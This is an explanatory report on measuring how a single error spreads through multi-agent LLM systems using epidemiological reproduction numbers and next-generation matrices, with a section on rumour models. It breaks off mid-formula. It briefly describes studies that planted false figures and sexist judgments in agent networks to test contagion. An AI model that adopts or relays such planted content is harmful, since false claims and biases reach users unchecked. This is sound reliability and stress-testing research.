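# Measuring How Far a Single Error Spreads Through a System of AI Agents

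## What does it mean for an error to spread from agent to agent?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on the messages it receives. It has a role, a set of instructions and often tools, such as web search. Developers increasingly use several agents for one task. One might gather facts, another analyse them and another write them up. In an *agent pipeline*, each agent's output becomes input for later agents, and no output goes back to earlier ones. An *agent network* is any arrangement of agents that communicate, including arrangements with loops, a central hub or a shared memory.

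This division of labour makes agents depend on one another. If an early agent gets a fact wrong, later agents may build on the mistake. Some researchers have begun to describe this spread with measures from epidemiology, the study of how diseases move through populations. The main one is the *reproduction number*, the average number of new cases that one case directly causes. Whether this measure suits agents depends on what passes between them.

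### One wrong figure in a four-agent pipeline

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline that answers questions about company accounts. A researcher agent extracts figures from official filings. An analyst agent computes changes and ratios from those figures, and a writer agent turns the analysis into a few hundred words of prose. A reviewer agent then checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent after the researcher sees only the text its predecessor produced, so none of them has access to the filings.

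In their example, the researcher agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true value is $63.1 billion. This mistake is the *seed error*, the single false claim or faulty step whose spread one wants to follow. The analyst uses the figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3 percent over the year. The writer uses this analysis to describe a company under cost pressure from supply chain disruptions. The reviewer finds the reasoning sound and approves the report.

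Given the example's numbers, the previous year's cost must have been about $65.7 billion, so the true figure would have shown a fall of about 4 percent. The writer explained a rise that did not happen, even though the analyst's arithmetic was correct and the reviewer carried out the check in its instructions.

Singh and Pawar also planted 346 errors of this kind across 140 questions by altering numbers in the researcher's output. With no checks between stages, 60.7 percent of the errors reached the final report.

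### Receiving an error is different from adopting it

*Exposure* to a false claim means that an agent has received it, and *adoption* means that the agent also asserts it or relies on it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test for adoption. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output logically implies the claim, or if the output's conclusion or action would no longer stand without the claim in the agent's input. Merely repeating the words does not count. The analyst's 8.3 percent meets the second condition, whether or not the analyst repeats the $71.2 billion.

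That last exclusion can change a study's conclusion. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) describes a planning agent that mentions the wrong city in order to flag it, pointing out that the booking record has Lisbon where the task has Barcelona. An earlier version of the paper had reported that travel-planning agents' rate of false statements rose by about a third when they read all of one another's output, and had called this contamination. Rodrigues later had three language models re-label the saved outputs of a subsequent run, separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. Of 50 outputs by agents exposed to the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another agent or source and none asserted it. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim. No human has yet checked those labels, and agents built on a different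 model did adopt the wrong city in 2 of 40 outputs. Even so, counting mentions would have badly overstated the spread.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, turn the distinction into four states that an observer can identify from the messages. For a given false claim, an agent has either not received it, received it without passing it on, asserted it or used it as true, or explicitly rejected it. The first three states correspond to susceptible, exposed and infectious in epidemiology, and the fourth is close to immune.

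Agents also respond in ways that have no obvious counterpart in disease. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that an agent may revise a misleading message and pass on something partly right. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes the case in which an agent receives a right answer and wrongly overrides it. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) planted sexist judgments in small networks and found that some models changed many of their decisions without following the planted bias, while others moved away from it. The planted message did damage in those cases that a count of adoptions would not include.

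### Who can pass an error to whom

How agents are connected determines which of them an error can reach. The table shows how many other agents can directly read one agent's wrong message in a network of five, the number Chataigner and colleagues used.

| Arrangement | Who reads whom | Direct readers of one wrong message |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent reads only its predecessor | 1 |
| Loop | A chain whose last agent reports back to the first | 1, and the error can return to where it began |
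| Star | A hub exchanges messages with four outer agents | 4 from the hub, 1 from an outer agent |
| Fully connected mesh | Every agent reads every other | 4 |
| Shared memory | Agents write to a common store and read from it | Every agent that later reads the entry |

Chataigner and colleagues use "mesh" only for a network in which each agent reads three of the other four. Yu and colleagues treat each agent's second turn in a loop as a new stage, so a loop that runs for a fixed number of rounds can be analysed as a longer pipeline.

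Shared memory differs from the others because a message stays available after the exchange that produced it. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 851 records of agent systems at work and found that different arrangements tend to fail in different ways. Chains tended to lose information as it passed from one agent to the next. In systems with a shared message pool, context piled up with no clear indication of what it applied to, and later agents reinterpreted what earlier ones had meant. An entry that was correct when written can therefore cause an error when another agent reads it.

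An error that reaches more agents is not necessarily adopted by more of them. An agent in a fully connected mesh receives the wrong message alongside several others that may be right. Chataigner and colleagues found that planting a biased judgment changed more decisions in chains and loops than in densely connected networks. The bias was crude and explicit, which may have made it easier for agents to resist when they also received messages from others.

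### Accumulation, copying and knock-on errors

Long tasks go wrong more often than short ones, and people describe several different processes as errors "compounding".

The simplest is the accumulation of independent errors. Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99 percent of the time, regardless of what happened before. The chance that a hundred steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, even though no error has spread from one step to another. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats this calculation as a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed as a law. One reason for doubt is that errors on successive steps are often related. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which earlier mistakes in a model's context make further mistakes more likely. Its manual analysis found something similar in roughly 20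 to 48 percent of failures, depending on the benchmark.

Copying is the kind of spread that most resembles infection. For example, one agent states a wrong destination, a second agent accepts it, and a third takes it from the second. All three agents now have the same false claim, and a single correction would remove it if it reached all of them.

A mistake can also cause knock-on errors, which are of a different kind from the original. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) lists ordinary examples, such as a missing filter or a wrong identifier that leaves everything afterwards consistent but wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger case, in which each error led to a different one. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent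 the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically entered less than a fifth of the way through the run, and the visible symptom came much later. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, we can't use these figures to estimate how often agents catch an error in time. They do suggest that an agent may see a correction without acting on it, just as it may see a mistake without adopting it.

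### The reproduction number

Demographers first used the reproduction number to count offspring, and epidemiologists, who write it as R, adopted it in the 1950s to count infections (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019, *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*). For agents, R is the average number of further agents that one affected agent directly causes to adopt the error.

If R is 2, one case leads to two in the next generation, then four, then eight. If R is 0.5, 100 separate seed errors would lead to about 50 further adoptions in the first generation and 25 in the next. Over all generations, each seed error would lead to an average of one further adoption.

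Spread can sustain itself in a large population if the reproduction number R is above one, and dies out if R is below one. Even when R is above one, an outbreak is not certain, because a chain of infections that starts from one case can still end early by chance (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021, *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*).

Epidemiologists distinguish the *basic* reproduction number, R0, which applies when everyone is still susceptible, from the *effective* reproduction number, which applies when some people are already immune. In the simplest model, set out by Huang and Morris (2025) in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, the effective number is R0 multiplied by the share of the population still susceptible. A disease with an R0 of 2 therefore has an effective number of 1 when half the population is immune. The *herd immunity threshold* is the share of the population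 that must be immune for the effective number to fall to 1. In this model it equals 1 − 1/R0, or about 67 percent for an R0 of 3.

R is the average number of new cases that each case causes. It does not measure how fast a disease spreads or how much harm it does. R can also vary for the same disease. Delamater and colleagues cite a review whose estimates for measles ranged from 3.7 to 203.3, partly because people in different places meet one another at different rates.

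The same dependence shows up in agents. Niu and colleagues connected six copies of one model in three ways, so that each agent had two, four or five neighbours, and planted a false claim in one agent. About a third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim in every arrangement, so the first generation of new adoptions averaged 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667, respectively. Adding connections raised the average from below one to above one, even though the adoption rate stayed about the same. The experiment was small, with 36 tasks and a single model, but it shows that R depends on both the number of agents that an affected agent reaches and the share of those that adopt the claim.

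Designers would want a reproduction number because it could put two very different systems on one scale and indicate when an error will die out unaided. Jamshidi (2026) uses it this way in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, reporting an effective reproduction number for a network of six agents of 1.08 without defences and 0.81 with a scheme that checks claims and isolates unreliable agents. If these values are read as they would be in epidemiology, a false claim would sustain itself without the scheme and fade with it.

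### What the borrowing assumes

Treating the spread of an error like the spread of a disease relies on several assumptions, and agents add difficulties that diseases don't have. Li, Blakeley and Smith (2011) argue in *The Failure of R0* that even for diseases, the many ways of calculating R0 seldom agree.

The simplest epidemic models assume a large population of similar individuals, each equally likely to meet any other. Agents, however, are few in number, have different jobs, and communicate with fixed partners. With an R of 2, one seed error should lead to seven cases by the second generation, counting the seed, but a six-agent network can have at most six. Epidemiologists can account for differences between individuals with a matrix calculation, but small numbers are harder to correct for. Vegvari and colleagues warn that R becomes unreliable when cases are few or come from an unusual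 part of the population.

The threshold of one also assumes repeated generations, because an error with R below one dies out only eventually. In a chain, each agent has a single direct reader, so R can never exceed one. Singh and Pawar's pipeline has three handoffs, and 60.7 percent of errors survive all three. If survival counts as adoption, that is about 0.85 new adoptions per handoff. That value would usually mean the error is dying out, but most of the errors are still present when the pipeline delivers its report after the third handoff.

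Finally, a case must remain the same kind of thing as it spreads, as measles does. But Boeing's $71.2 billion figure became a percentage, then a story about supply chains, then an approval. Counting only restatements of the original figure will miss much of the damage, while counting everything that depends on it will combine claims that are not equally easy for a later agent to catch. When Singh and Pawar asked a separate model to find the planted errors without access to the filings, it caught 72 percent in the researcher's output and 51 percent in the reviewer's. An R averaged over those stages may not accurately describe any of them.

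## How is a reproduction number calculated for a network of agents?

When members of a population differ, the number of new cases an infection causes depends on who is infected. Epidemiologists therefore count new cases separately for each type of individual, then calculate how fast infections grow across all types combined. Several researchers adapted this method to AI agents in 2026, but their formulas differ, so the same network's reproduction number can be above the threshold of 1 under one formula and below it under another.

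### The next-generation matrix

In the five-agent star from earlier, the four outer agents exchange messages only with the hub. If an agent that adopts a false claim has a 0.55 chance of passing it to each agent that reads its messages, a hub that adopts the claim causes 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 new adoptions on average, while an outer agent causes 0.55.

Neither number works as the reproduction number R. The hub's 2.2 suggests rapid growth, but all the new cases are outer agents, and each of those causes only 0.55 more. The outer agent's 0.55 suggests that the error will die out, but its one possible new case is the hub. A *next-generation matrix* keeps track of both steps. It is a table of how many new cases each kind of case produces in each kind of recipient:

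| New cases among | From one affected hub | From one affected outer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 0 | 0.55 |
| Outer agents | 2.2 | 0 |

Starting with one affected hub and applying the table repeatedly gives 2.2 outer agents, then 1.21 hubs, then 2.66 outer agents, then 1.46 hubs. The numbers grow by a factor of 1.21 every two generations, or √1.21 = 1.1 per generation. This long-run growth factor is the matrix's *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues.

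Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990) defined R0 as this number in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*. Epidemiologists usually describe R0 as the number of new cases that a "typical" case causes. With the matrix, a typical case can be defined exactly as a random draw from the mix of cases that grows without changing its proportions. In the star, that mix is two outer agents for every hub. Together, these three cause 2.2 new cases among outer agents and 1.1 among hubs, so both groups grow by a factor of 1.1.

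Diekmann and colleagues use the example of a disease that passes between people and mosquitoes, which has the same two-step structure. The larger of the two direct counts is only an upper bound on R0, because the next generation will consist of the other type. They also mention an older convention that counts the human cases one human case causes through mosquitoes. That count covers two generations, so for the star it would be 1.21 instead of 1.1.

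With this definition, the threshold of one still determines whether a disease can invade a population. The calculation doesn't account for susceptible individuals running out as the disease spreads. To guarantee that every introduction leads to growth when R0 is above one, we must also assume that the infection can pass from any type of individual to any other, directly or through intermediaries. Agent pipelines don't meet this condition, because nothing flows back to earlier agents.

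### Deciding what counts as a new case

In many diseases an infected person passes through stages, such as exposed and then infectious. *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission* (van den Driessche and Watmough, 2002) shows how to build the next-generation matrix for such diseases from two other matrices. F holds the rates at which people in each stage cause new infections. V holds the rates at which infected people change stage, recover or die, and its inverse gives the average time they spend in each stage. Multiplying a rate by a time gives a number of infections, so the next-generation matrix is FV⁻¹.

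Suppose 80 percent of exposed people live long enough to become infectious, and each of them infects 0.5 people a month for an average of four months. R0 is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.6.

To use this method, a modeller must decide which changes count as new infections. Van den Driessche and Watmough discuss a tuberculosis model in which treatment sometimes fails and the patient goes back to the exposed stage. They regard this as the same infection continuing. With one illustrative set of rates, their formulas give an R0 of 1.5 if failed treatments don't count as new infections, 1.4 if they do, and 1.18 if becoming infectious also counts. The three versions are always on the same side of one, so the choice doesn't affect whether the model predicts that the disease can invade.

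*The Failure of R0* gives a more extreme example. A modeller can add a term to an equation and subtract it again, which changes nothing about the disease, and then label the added term "new infections". With suitable numbers, this lowers the calculated R0 from 2 to 1.17.

The reproduction number, R, depends on what counts as a new adoption of a false claim. An agent might accept a correction and later go back to the claim, or it might repeat the claim in a second turn. Two researchers who disagree about whether these are new adoptions could calculate different values of R from the same messages. Their values could still be useful for telling growth from decline, but an R of 1.5 doesn't show that a system is worse than one with an R of 1.2 unless both numbers follow the same counting rule.

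### Exposure, adoption and correction

Niu and colleagues build a next-generation matrix for a single false claim. Their four states, described earlier, are susceptible, exposed, infectious and corrected. An agent moves between them at certain rates, and each entry in the matrix combines the rates for one sender and one recipient. In simpler symbols than theirs, the entry is:

(T / g) × (a / (a + r)) × (f / (f + c))

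- T / g is the number of times the sender exposes the recipient to the claim before giving it up. T is the rate of exposure, and g is the rate at which the sender accepts a correction.
- a / (a + r) is the chance that an exposed recipient adopts the claim (at rate a) before rejecting it (at rate r).
- f / (f + c) is the chance that the recipient is susceptible in the first place. Agents acquire evidence against the claim through preventive checks at rate c, and lose that evidence at rate f, for instance when it drops out of their context.

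Suppose a sender exposes a particular recipient to a claim 0.22 times per round and keeps the claim for an average of five rounds, for a total of 1.1 expected exposures. If the recipient is susceptible 80 percent of the time and adopts the claim in 62.5 percent of those cases, the entry is 1.1 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.55, the same value as in the star.

The formula separates three ways to limit an error's spread. Preventive checks reduce the number of susceptible agents, rejection reduces the chance of adoption, and faster correction gives an affected agent less time to pass the claim on. If an agent adopts and rejects claims twice as fast, a / (a + r) stays the same, so the error spreads sooner but R doesn't change.

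The effect of a check also depends on its position. If a check halves the hub's chance of adopting the claim from any outer agent, the spectral radius of the star falls from 1.1 to 0.78. The same check on one outer agent lowers it only to 1.03. A designer could not tell from the average adoption probability alone that only the first check brings R below one.

### Why adding links may or may not raise R

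The effect of extra links depends on what happens to a sender's existing links when it gains another reader. Niu and colleagues analyze two possibilities, assuming that all agents are equally susceptible.

One way to calculate the reproduction number, R, assumes that every link carries the same amount of exposure. R is then the expected number of adoptions per link multiplied by ρ(A), the spectral radius of A. A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. If all links run both ways and every agent has the same number of neighbours, ρ(A) equals that number. For example, with six agents and 0.3 expected adoptions per link, R is 0.6 in a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, and 1.5 if every agent reads every other, because each then has five neighbours.

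In the other, each sender has a fixed total exposure, which it divides among its readers. If each of the six agents in the ring causes 0.3 adoptions through each of its two links, its total is 0.6. In the fully connected network, each agent divides this total over five links, at 0.12 each, and R is still 0.6. The result holds for any arrangement in which every agent has at least one reader. Each affected agent causes the same expected number of new adoptions wherever it sits, so the expected number of new adoptions is multiplied by R in each generation.

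Fixed exposure seems to describe most agent systems better than a fixed budget does. Software can copy a message to five agents as easily as to one, and each gets the full text. The experiment by Niu and colleagues worked this way, and the average number of new adoptions rose with the number of neighbours. A fixed budget would suit an agent that can hold only a limited number of conversations, or that can consult only one colleague at a time.

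An agent that reads from many sources might also give each one less weight. If it divided a fixed amount of attention equally among them, extra links would again leave R unchanged. A study that reports only how agents are connected therefore doesn't give enough information to predict the effect of a new link.

### When agents rarely drop a claim

Xie and colleagues use a model that advances in rounds. In each round, every affected agent has one chance to pass the claim to each of its readers, and succeeds with probability β. Each affected agent also has a probability δ of dropping the claim, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check. Their formula is:

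R ≈ β × ρ(A) / δ

An agent that drops a claim with probability δ per round keeps it for 1/δ rounds on average, so β/δ is roughly the number of successful attempts per link over that time. The formula has the same structure as Niu and colleagues' formula for fixed exposure.

The derivation assumes that very few agents have adopted the claim. An agent with two affected neighbours, each with a 0.55 chance of convincing it, has a 1 − 0.45² = 0.80 chance of adopting the claim. The simplified model adds the two chances and gets 1.1, which can't be a probability. In a population of thousands, an agent will rarely have two affected neighbours early on, but in a group of five this may happen after a single round.

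More seriously, a small δ can inflate R. For the five-agent star, ρ(A) is 2. If β is 0.55 and agents drop the claim after one round, R is 1.1. If they have a 5 percent chance of dropping it each round, R is 22, even though an error can reach only four other agents. Xie and colleagues warn that R becomes unreliable when δ is close to zero, and recommend instead checking whether β × ρ(A) is greater than δ. But they fitted a δ of 0.000 to their own star networks. At that value, any chance of adoption passes the test for growth, so the test can't distinguish a mildly contagious error from a highly contagious one.

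An error can spread faster in a system with a lower R. In the star with β = 0.55 and δ = 1, R is 1.1 and the number of affected agents initially grows by 10 percent per round. With β = 0.055 and δ = 0.05, R doubles to 2.2 but initial growth falls to 6 percent per round. The first system would therefore be more dangerous for a workflow that stops after ten rounds.

### Averages and modelled probabilities

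Jamshidi uses a simpler calculation. Each entry in his matrix is the probability that one agent adopts a claim from another. He adds up each agent's row and defines R as the average of these sums.

In the star, the eight directions in which messages can travel each contribute 0.55, so the average over five agents is 8 × 0.55 / 5 = 0.88. This is the expected number of direct adoptions if a seed error starts at a randomly chosen agent. But later cases aren't randomly distributed. The hub has four neighbours that could pass it the claim, so it is more likely to become a case than any single outer agent, and it causes more new cases when it does. The average doesn't account for this, which is why it is below one while the spectral radius is above one.

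When links go both ways and all have the same adoption probability, Jamshidi's average can't be higher than the spectral radius. This follows from a step in one of Niu and colleagues' proofs, which shows that ρ(A) is then at least as large as the average number of neighbours. Jamshidi's paper contains both measures. It gives the spectral radius as the formal test of stability and the average as a more interpretable indicator of risk, but applies the threshold of one to each.

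In Jamshidi's main result, R fell from 1.08 to 0.81 when he added a defence, but an average below one doesn't guarantee that errors will die out in a network with hubs. In a two-way star of six agents, for example, an average row sum of 0.81 corresponds to a spectral radius of about 1.09. Jamshidi didn't test a star, but some of his networks had hubs with a large share of the links.

The source of the probabilities is also a problem. Jamshidi calculates them with a formula based on the sender's confidence, how much the two agents disagree, and how strongly the network connects them, rather than by counting adoptions. The formula doesn't include whether the claim is true, so it treats an agent that sensibly accepts a correct answer the same as one that accepts a mistake.

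The experiment then uses these probabilities to control what agents read. For each link, the published algorithm calculates the probability and makes a random draw to decide whether to add the sender's message to the recipient's context. What the paper calls adoption is therefore only delivery at this step, because the recipient may still reject what the message says.

This makes R partly an input to the experiment. Anything that lowers agents' confidence will lower the calculated probabilities, and therefore R, even if agents remain just as willing to believe the false claims they receive. Average confidence fell under Jamshidi's defence. The rate of false claims, which he measured separately, also fell, so the defence may still have worked, but the drop in R is not independent evidence that it did. The paper also lists an R of 0.34 for a single agent working alone. An agent with no readers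 can't cause another agent to adopt an error, so this value can't be a reproduction number in the usual sense.

### A matrix of changed preferences

The matrix in *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) resembles a next-generation matrix but does not count cases. Liu studied how agents that judge one another's work pass on preferences for certain ways of solving problems, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence. Each agent had a set of weights that determined how often it used each of five strategies. A second agent compared pairs of its answers, and after each comparison the first agent became more likely to use the winning strategy and less likely to use the losing one. After 20 rounds, Liu measured how far the weights had moved relative to their original size.

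These relative changes fill the matrix, except on the diagonal, where Liu puts a 1 for each agent's influence on itself. He interprets a spectral radius well above one as a sign that preferences will cascade through a fully connected network. The spectral radius was 1.391 for three agents built on the same model and 1.296 for three built on different models.

The ones on the diagonal largely explain these values. With them, any positive influence between agents that can feed back to its source makes the spectral radius exceed one. Liu acknowledges this and says that subtracting the ones would be closer to how epidemiologists define a threshold. The subtraction leaves 0.391 and 0.296. The original spectral radius is more like the growth per round in Xie and colleagues' model when δ is zero, because agents in Liu's original matrix never lose any of a preference they have acquired.

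Liu's measure also counts an agent's movement in any direction, not only towards its evaluator's preference. To see how much of the change might be noise, he replaced the evaluators with coin flips. The average change was 0.134, compared with 0.202 for real evaluators. If all six entries between three agents were 0.134, the spectral radius would be about 1.27, close to the value for the three different models. Random judgments would therefore also look like the start of a cascade.

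Changes were larger with real evaluators, which suggests that evaluators do have some influence. But Liu's number measures the size of a shift in behaviour, so we can't compare it with a count of agents that have adopted a particular false claim.

### Different arrangements of the same five agents

The table below applies the main definitions to four arrangements of five agents, with a 0.55 chance of adoption on every link.

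| Arrangement | Spectral radius | Average row sum | Direct adoptions from the agent with most readers | Direct adoptions from the agent with fewest readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0 |
| One-way loop | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Two-way star | 1.1 | 0.88 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Fully connected mesh | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The definitions agree in the loop and the mesh, where every agent has the same number of readers. They would also agree in the star if each sender had a fixed budget, because the hub and the outer agents would then cause the same number of adoptions. The choice of definition therefore matters most in networks with hubs and networks where messages travel in one direction.

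The chain's spectral radius of zero follows from the definition. The spectral radius describes growth over many generations, and a five-agent chain can't produce a fifth generation of new adoptions because no agent is left to read the message. The value would be zero even if every agent adopted every error. The same is true of any agent pipeline, including Singh and Pawar's. The earlier figure of about 0.85 adoptions per handoff in that pipeline is a direct count and a much better guide to the damage.

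In the star, the spectral radius has the opposite fault. The calculation that gives 1.1 counts a new case when an outer agent passes the claim back to the hub it came from. This makes sense if the hub has since dropped the claim and can adopt it again, as agents can in Niu and colleagues' model. But suppose that agents keep a claim once they adopt it, and that each link offers only one chance of adoption. An error that starts at the hub then leads to an average of 2.2 further adoptions and stops after one generation. An error that starts at an outer agent leads to an average of 1.46 further adoptions, 0.55 by the hub and 0.91 by the other three outer agents. We can calculate these totals directly for a system this small, but a single value of R can't represent them because they depend on where the error starts.

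## How well have epidemic measures worked for misinformation?

Researchers have compared the spread of information with the spread of disease since at least the 1960s. Epidemic models can often reproduce how a past rumour grew, and they can help researchers compare ways of slowing false news. They have been much less useful for predicting which new story will spread. Some reasons for this mixed record are specific to people and social media platforms, but others would apply to any network that passes messages, including one made of AI agents.

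### A rumour model without a threshold

Goffman and Newill applied epidemic mathematics to the spread of ideas in *Generalization of Epidemic Theory* (1964). They argued in *Communication and Epidemic Processes* (1967) that the theory suits any population, human or not, whose members pass on information.

In *Epidemics and Rumours*, Daley and Kendall (1964) agreed that the same mathematical techniques apply to both, but warned that even the broad conclusions might differ. A rumour model depends on what the modeller thinks makes a rumour grow and fade.

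Daley and Kendall's rumour model has three groups of people. *Ignorants* haven't heard the rumour, *spreaders* pass it on, and *stiflers* know it but no longer repeat it. An ignorant who meets a spreader becomes a spreader. When two spreaders meet, both become stiflers, and a spreader who meets a stifler also becomes one. In a simpler version that Maki and Thompson published in 1973, when two spreaders meet, only the one who started the conversation becomes a stifler. *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor* (2020) notes that both versions lead to the same equations for large populations.

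In these models, people stop repeating a rumour when they find out that others already know it. In the standard epidemic model, SIR ("susceptible, infected, removed"), people recover after a while regardless of whom they meet.

This difference removes the threshold of one. When a rumour starts, almost everyone is ignorant, so spreaders hardly ever meet somebody who already knows and have no reason to stop. The rumour therefore grows even if it convinces few listeners. A disease can die out in the same situation, because patients may recover before they infect anyone. The textbook *Epidemic Modelling* notes that, in general, different ways of leaving the infectious group can lead to different conclusions about thresholds.

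The model also predicts that about a fifth of people never hear the rumour. For Maki and Thompson's version, we can show this by counting conversations. Each person who hears the rumour does so in one successful conversation, and later starts exactly one failed conversation, after which they stop. That makes two conversations for every person who hears. If x is the share of people who never hear, there are 2(1 − x) conversations per member of the population. When spreaders choose their listeners at random, the chance that nobody chooses a given person is e^(−2(1−x)). This chance must equal x:

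x = e^(−2(1−x))

The solution is about 0.203. *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour* (2020) credits Sudbury with proving that the share of people who never hear the rumour approaches this value in large populations.

The equivalent equation for an SIR epidemic is x = e^(−R0(1−x)), so a rumour reaches the same share of people as a disease with an R0 of 2. Halving R0 to 1 would stop the disease, but making the rumour half as convincing would not stop the rumour, because the 2 in its equation comes from counting one success and one failure per person. If ignorant listeners accepted the rumour only half the time, the 2 would become 1.5, and about 58 percent of people would still come to accept it.

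Spreaders' persistence strongly affects how many people hear a rumor. If spreaders give up only after two failed conversations, the 2 becomes a 3, and about 6 percent of people never hear it. If they give up after three, 2 percent never hear it.

A threshold can reappear when people talk only to a few fixed neighbours, as in the branching networks that *Stochastic rumors on random trees* (2021) studies. One of each spreader's neighbours is the person who told them the rumour, and a spreader who talks to that person again stops spreading it. If spreaders choose among their neighbours at random, a spreader with three neighbours tells an average of 0.89 new people, and a spreader with four tells 1.22. The rumour can therefore keep going in a large network where everyone has four neighbours, but not in one where everyone has three. Agents also tend to have a small number of fixed partners. Whether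 their errors have a threshold would depend on how many partners they have and on what makes an agent stop repeating a claim.

### Fitting a curve after the event

Epidemic models have described the growth of topics and rumours with some success. In *Epidemiological Modeling of News and Rumors on Twitter*, Jin, Dougherty and colleagues (2013) fitted an extended epidemic model to eight events. The model allowed for people who take time to decide whether to repeat a story and for sceptics who choose not to, and it closely matched the growth in tweets.

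In *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020) estimated R0 for five platforms. They collected about 1.3 million posts and 7.5 million comments on COVID-19 from the first 45 days of 2020, and counted how many users had posted about it by each day. They then fitted the SIR model to each platform's counts, along with a simpler model in which growth starts exponential and gradually slows. The table shows the ranges they obtained for R0.

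| Platform | R0, slowing exponential model | R0, SIR model |
|---|---|---|
| Gab | 1.42–1.52 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Reddit | 1.44–1.51 | 2.4–2.8 |
| YouTube | 1.56–1.70 | 3.2–3.5 |
| Twitter | 1.65–2.06 | 4.0–5.1 |
| Instagram | 2.02–2.64 | 110–160 |

All the R0 estimates are above one, and the two models rank the platforms in much the same order. But the estimates differ too much to be used for anything that depends on the size of R0. For Twitter, the first model implies a herd immunity threshold of 39 to 51 percent of users, and the SIR model implies 75 to 80 percent.

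Part of the disagreement may come from the units of time. The exponential model measures time in days, so its R0 is roughly the factor by which the number of authors grows each day at the start. This equals the number of new authors per author only if a generation takes exactly one day. The SIR estimate for Instagram has a different problem, because the number of people posting there jumped abruptly, which Cinelli and colleagues acknowledge a standard epidemic model can't explain.

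These values also count any user who posts about COVID-19 as a "case", whether or not the post is true, so they don't measure misinformation. Cinelli and colleagues separately classified the news outlets that posts linked to as reliable or questionable, and found that links to the two kinds grew in proportion to each other. For every 100 posts with reliable links, there were about 11 with questionable links on Twitter and 70 on Gab, a lightly moderated platform with a largely far-right user base. Gab had by far the highest proportion of questionable links but one of the lowest R0 values.

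Even the growth in posting may not have come mainly from contagion. Posting patterns changed around 20 January, when the World Health Organization issued its first situation report, so many users may have been reacting to the same news rather than to one another.

A growth curve alone can't show whether something spread from person to person. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, point out that the S-shaped curve typical of an epidemic, with rapid growth followed by levelling off, is also consistent with marketing or mass media. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, describe two items whose growth curves were almost indistinguishable, even though nearly everyone got one of them from a single account and the other passed through many generations of users.

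Modellers can add features to a model when a standard epidemic curve doesn't fit. *Covid-19 infodemic reveals new tipping point epidemiology and a revised R formula* (2020) mapped about 6,000 linked online communities with some 10 million users. Their activity had several peaks, whereas a standard epidemic has one. The paper derives a new reproduction number for spread across several platforms. This number may describe the data better, but it is yet another quantity that researchers call R.

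Epidemic models summarize past spread compactly and can support rough comparisons between platforms. But a good fit is weak evidence that people passed the information to one another, and the estimated R0 may depend more on the model than on the platform.

### Large reach with a reproduction number below one

Researchers need to know who got content from whom to find out how it spreads. Goel, Watts and Goldstein traced adoptions in seven online settings, including news on Twitter, a Facebook application and a paid telephone service. They counted only deliberate acts, such as posting a link or buying the service. A *cascade* is an original adoption and all the adoptions that descend from it. Most cascades ended within one step of the first adopter. Goel reports in Messy Matters' *This Post Won't Go Viral* that 70 to 95 percent of cascades had only one adopter.

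The later study by Goel and colleagues followed about a billion separate introductions of news stories, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter, enough to include the rare ones that spread widely. The average cascade had 1.3 posts including the original, so each post led directly to about 0.23 further posts on average (0.3 / 1.3). Only about one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts.

Goel and colleagues measured the shape of these larger cascades with *structural virality*, the average distance between all pairs of people in a cascade. If 99 people all repost from one account, almost every pair is two steps apart, and the structural virality is 1.98. If the item instead passes along a chain of 100 people, it is 33.7. Structural virality is low for a broadcast from one source and high for spread through many generations.

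Most large cascades were closer to broadcasts. Among pictures and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the median structural virality was below 3. Petitions had a median of 7 to 8, which corresponds to three or four generations of branching. The correlation between size and structural virality was only 0.2 for news and close to zero for pictures and videos. Items more often became popular because an account with a huge following posted them than because they spread through long chains of reposts.

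Goel and colleagues then simulated an epidemic on a network of 25 million accounts. They defined r as the average number of followers multiplied by the chance that each follower reposts. When a few accounts had enormous followings and r was about 0.5, the simulations reproduced several features of the real cascades, including how their sizes varied. Simulations in which most accounts had similar numbers of followers didn't match the data.

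An r of 0.5 would normally mean that every cascade dies out quickly. In a network with hubs, however, large outbreaks become possible when

r > 1 / (1 + (σ/k)²)

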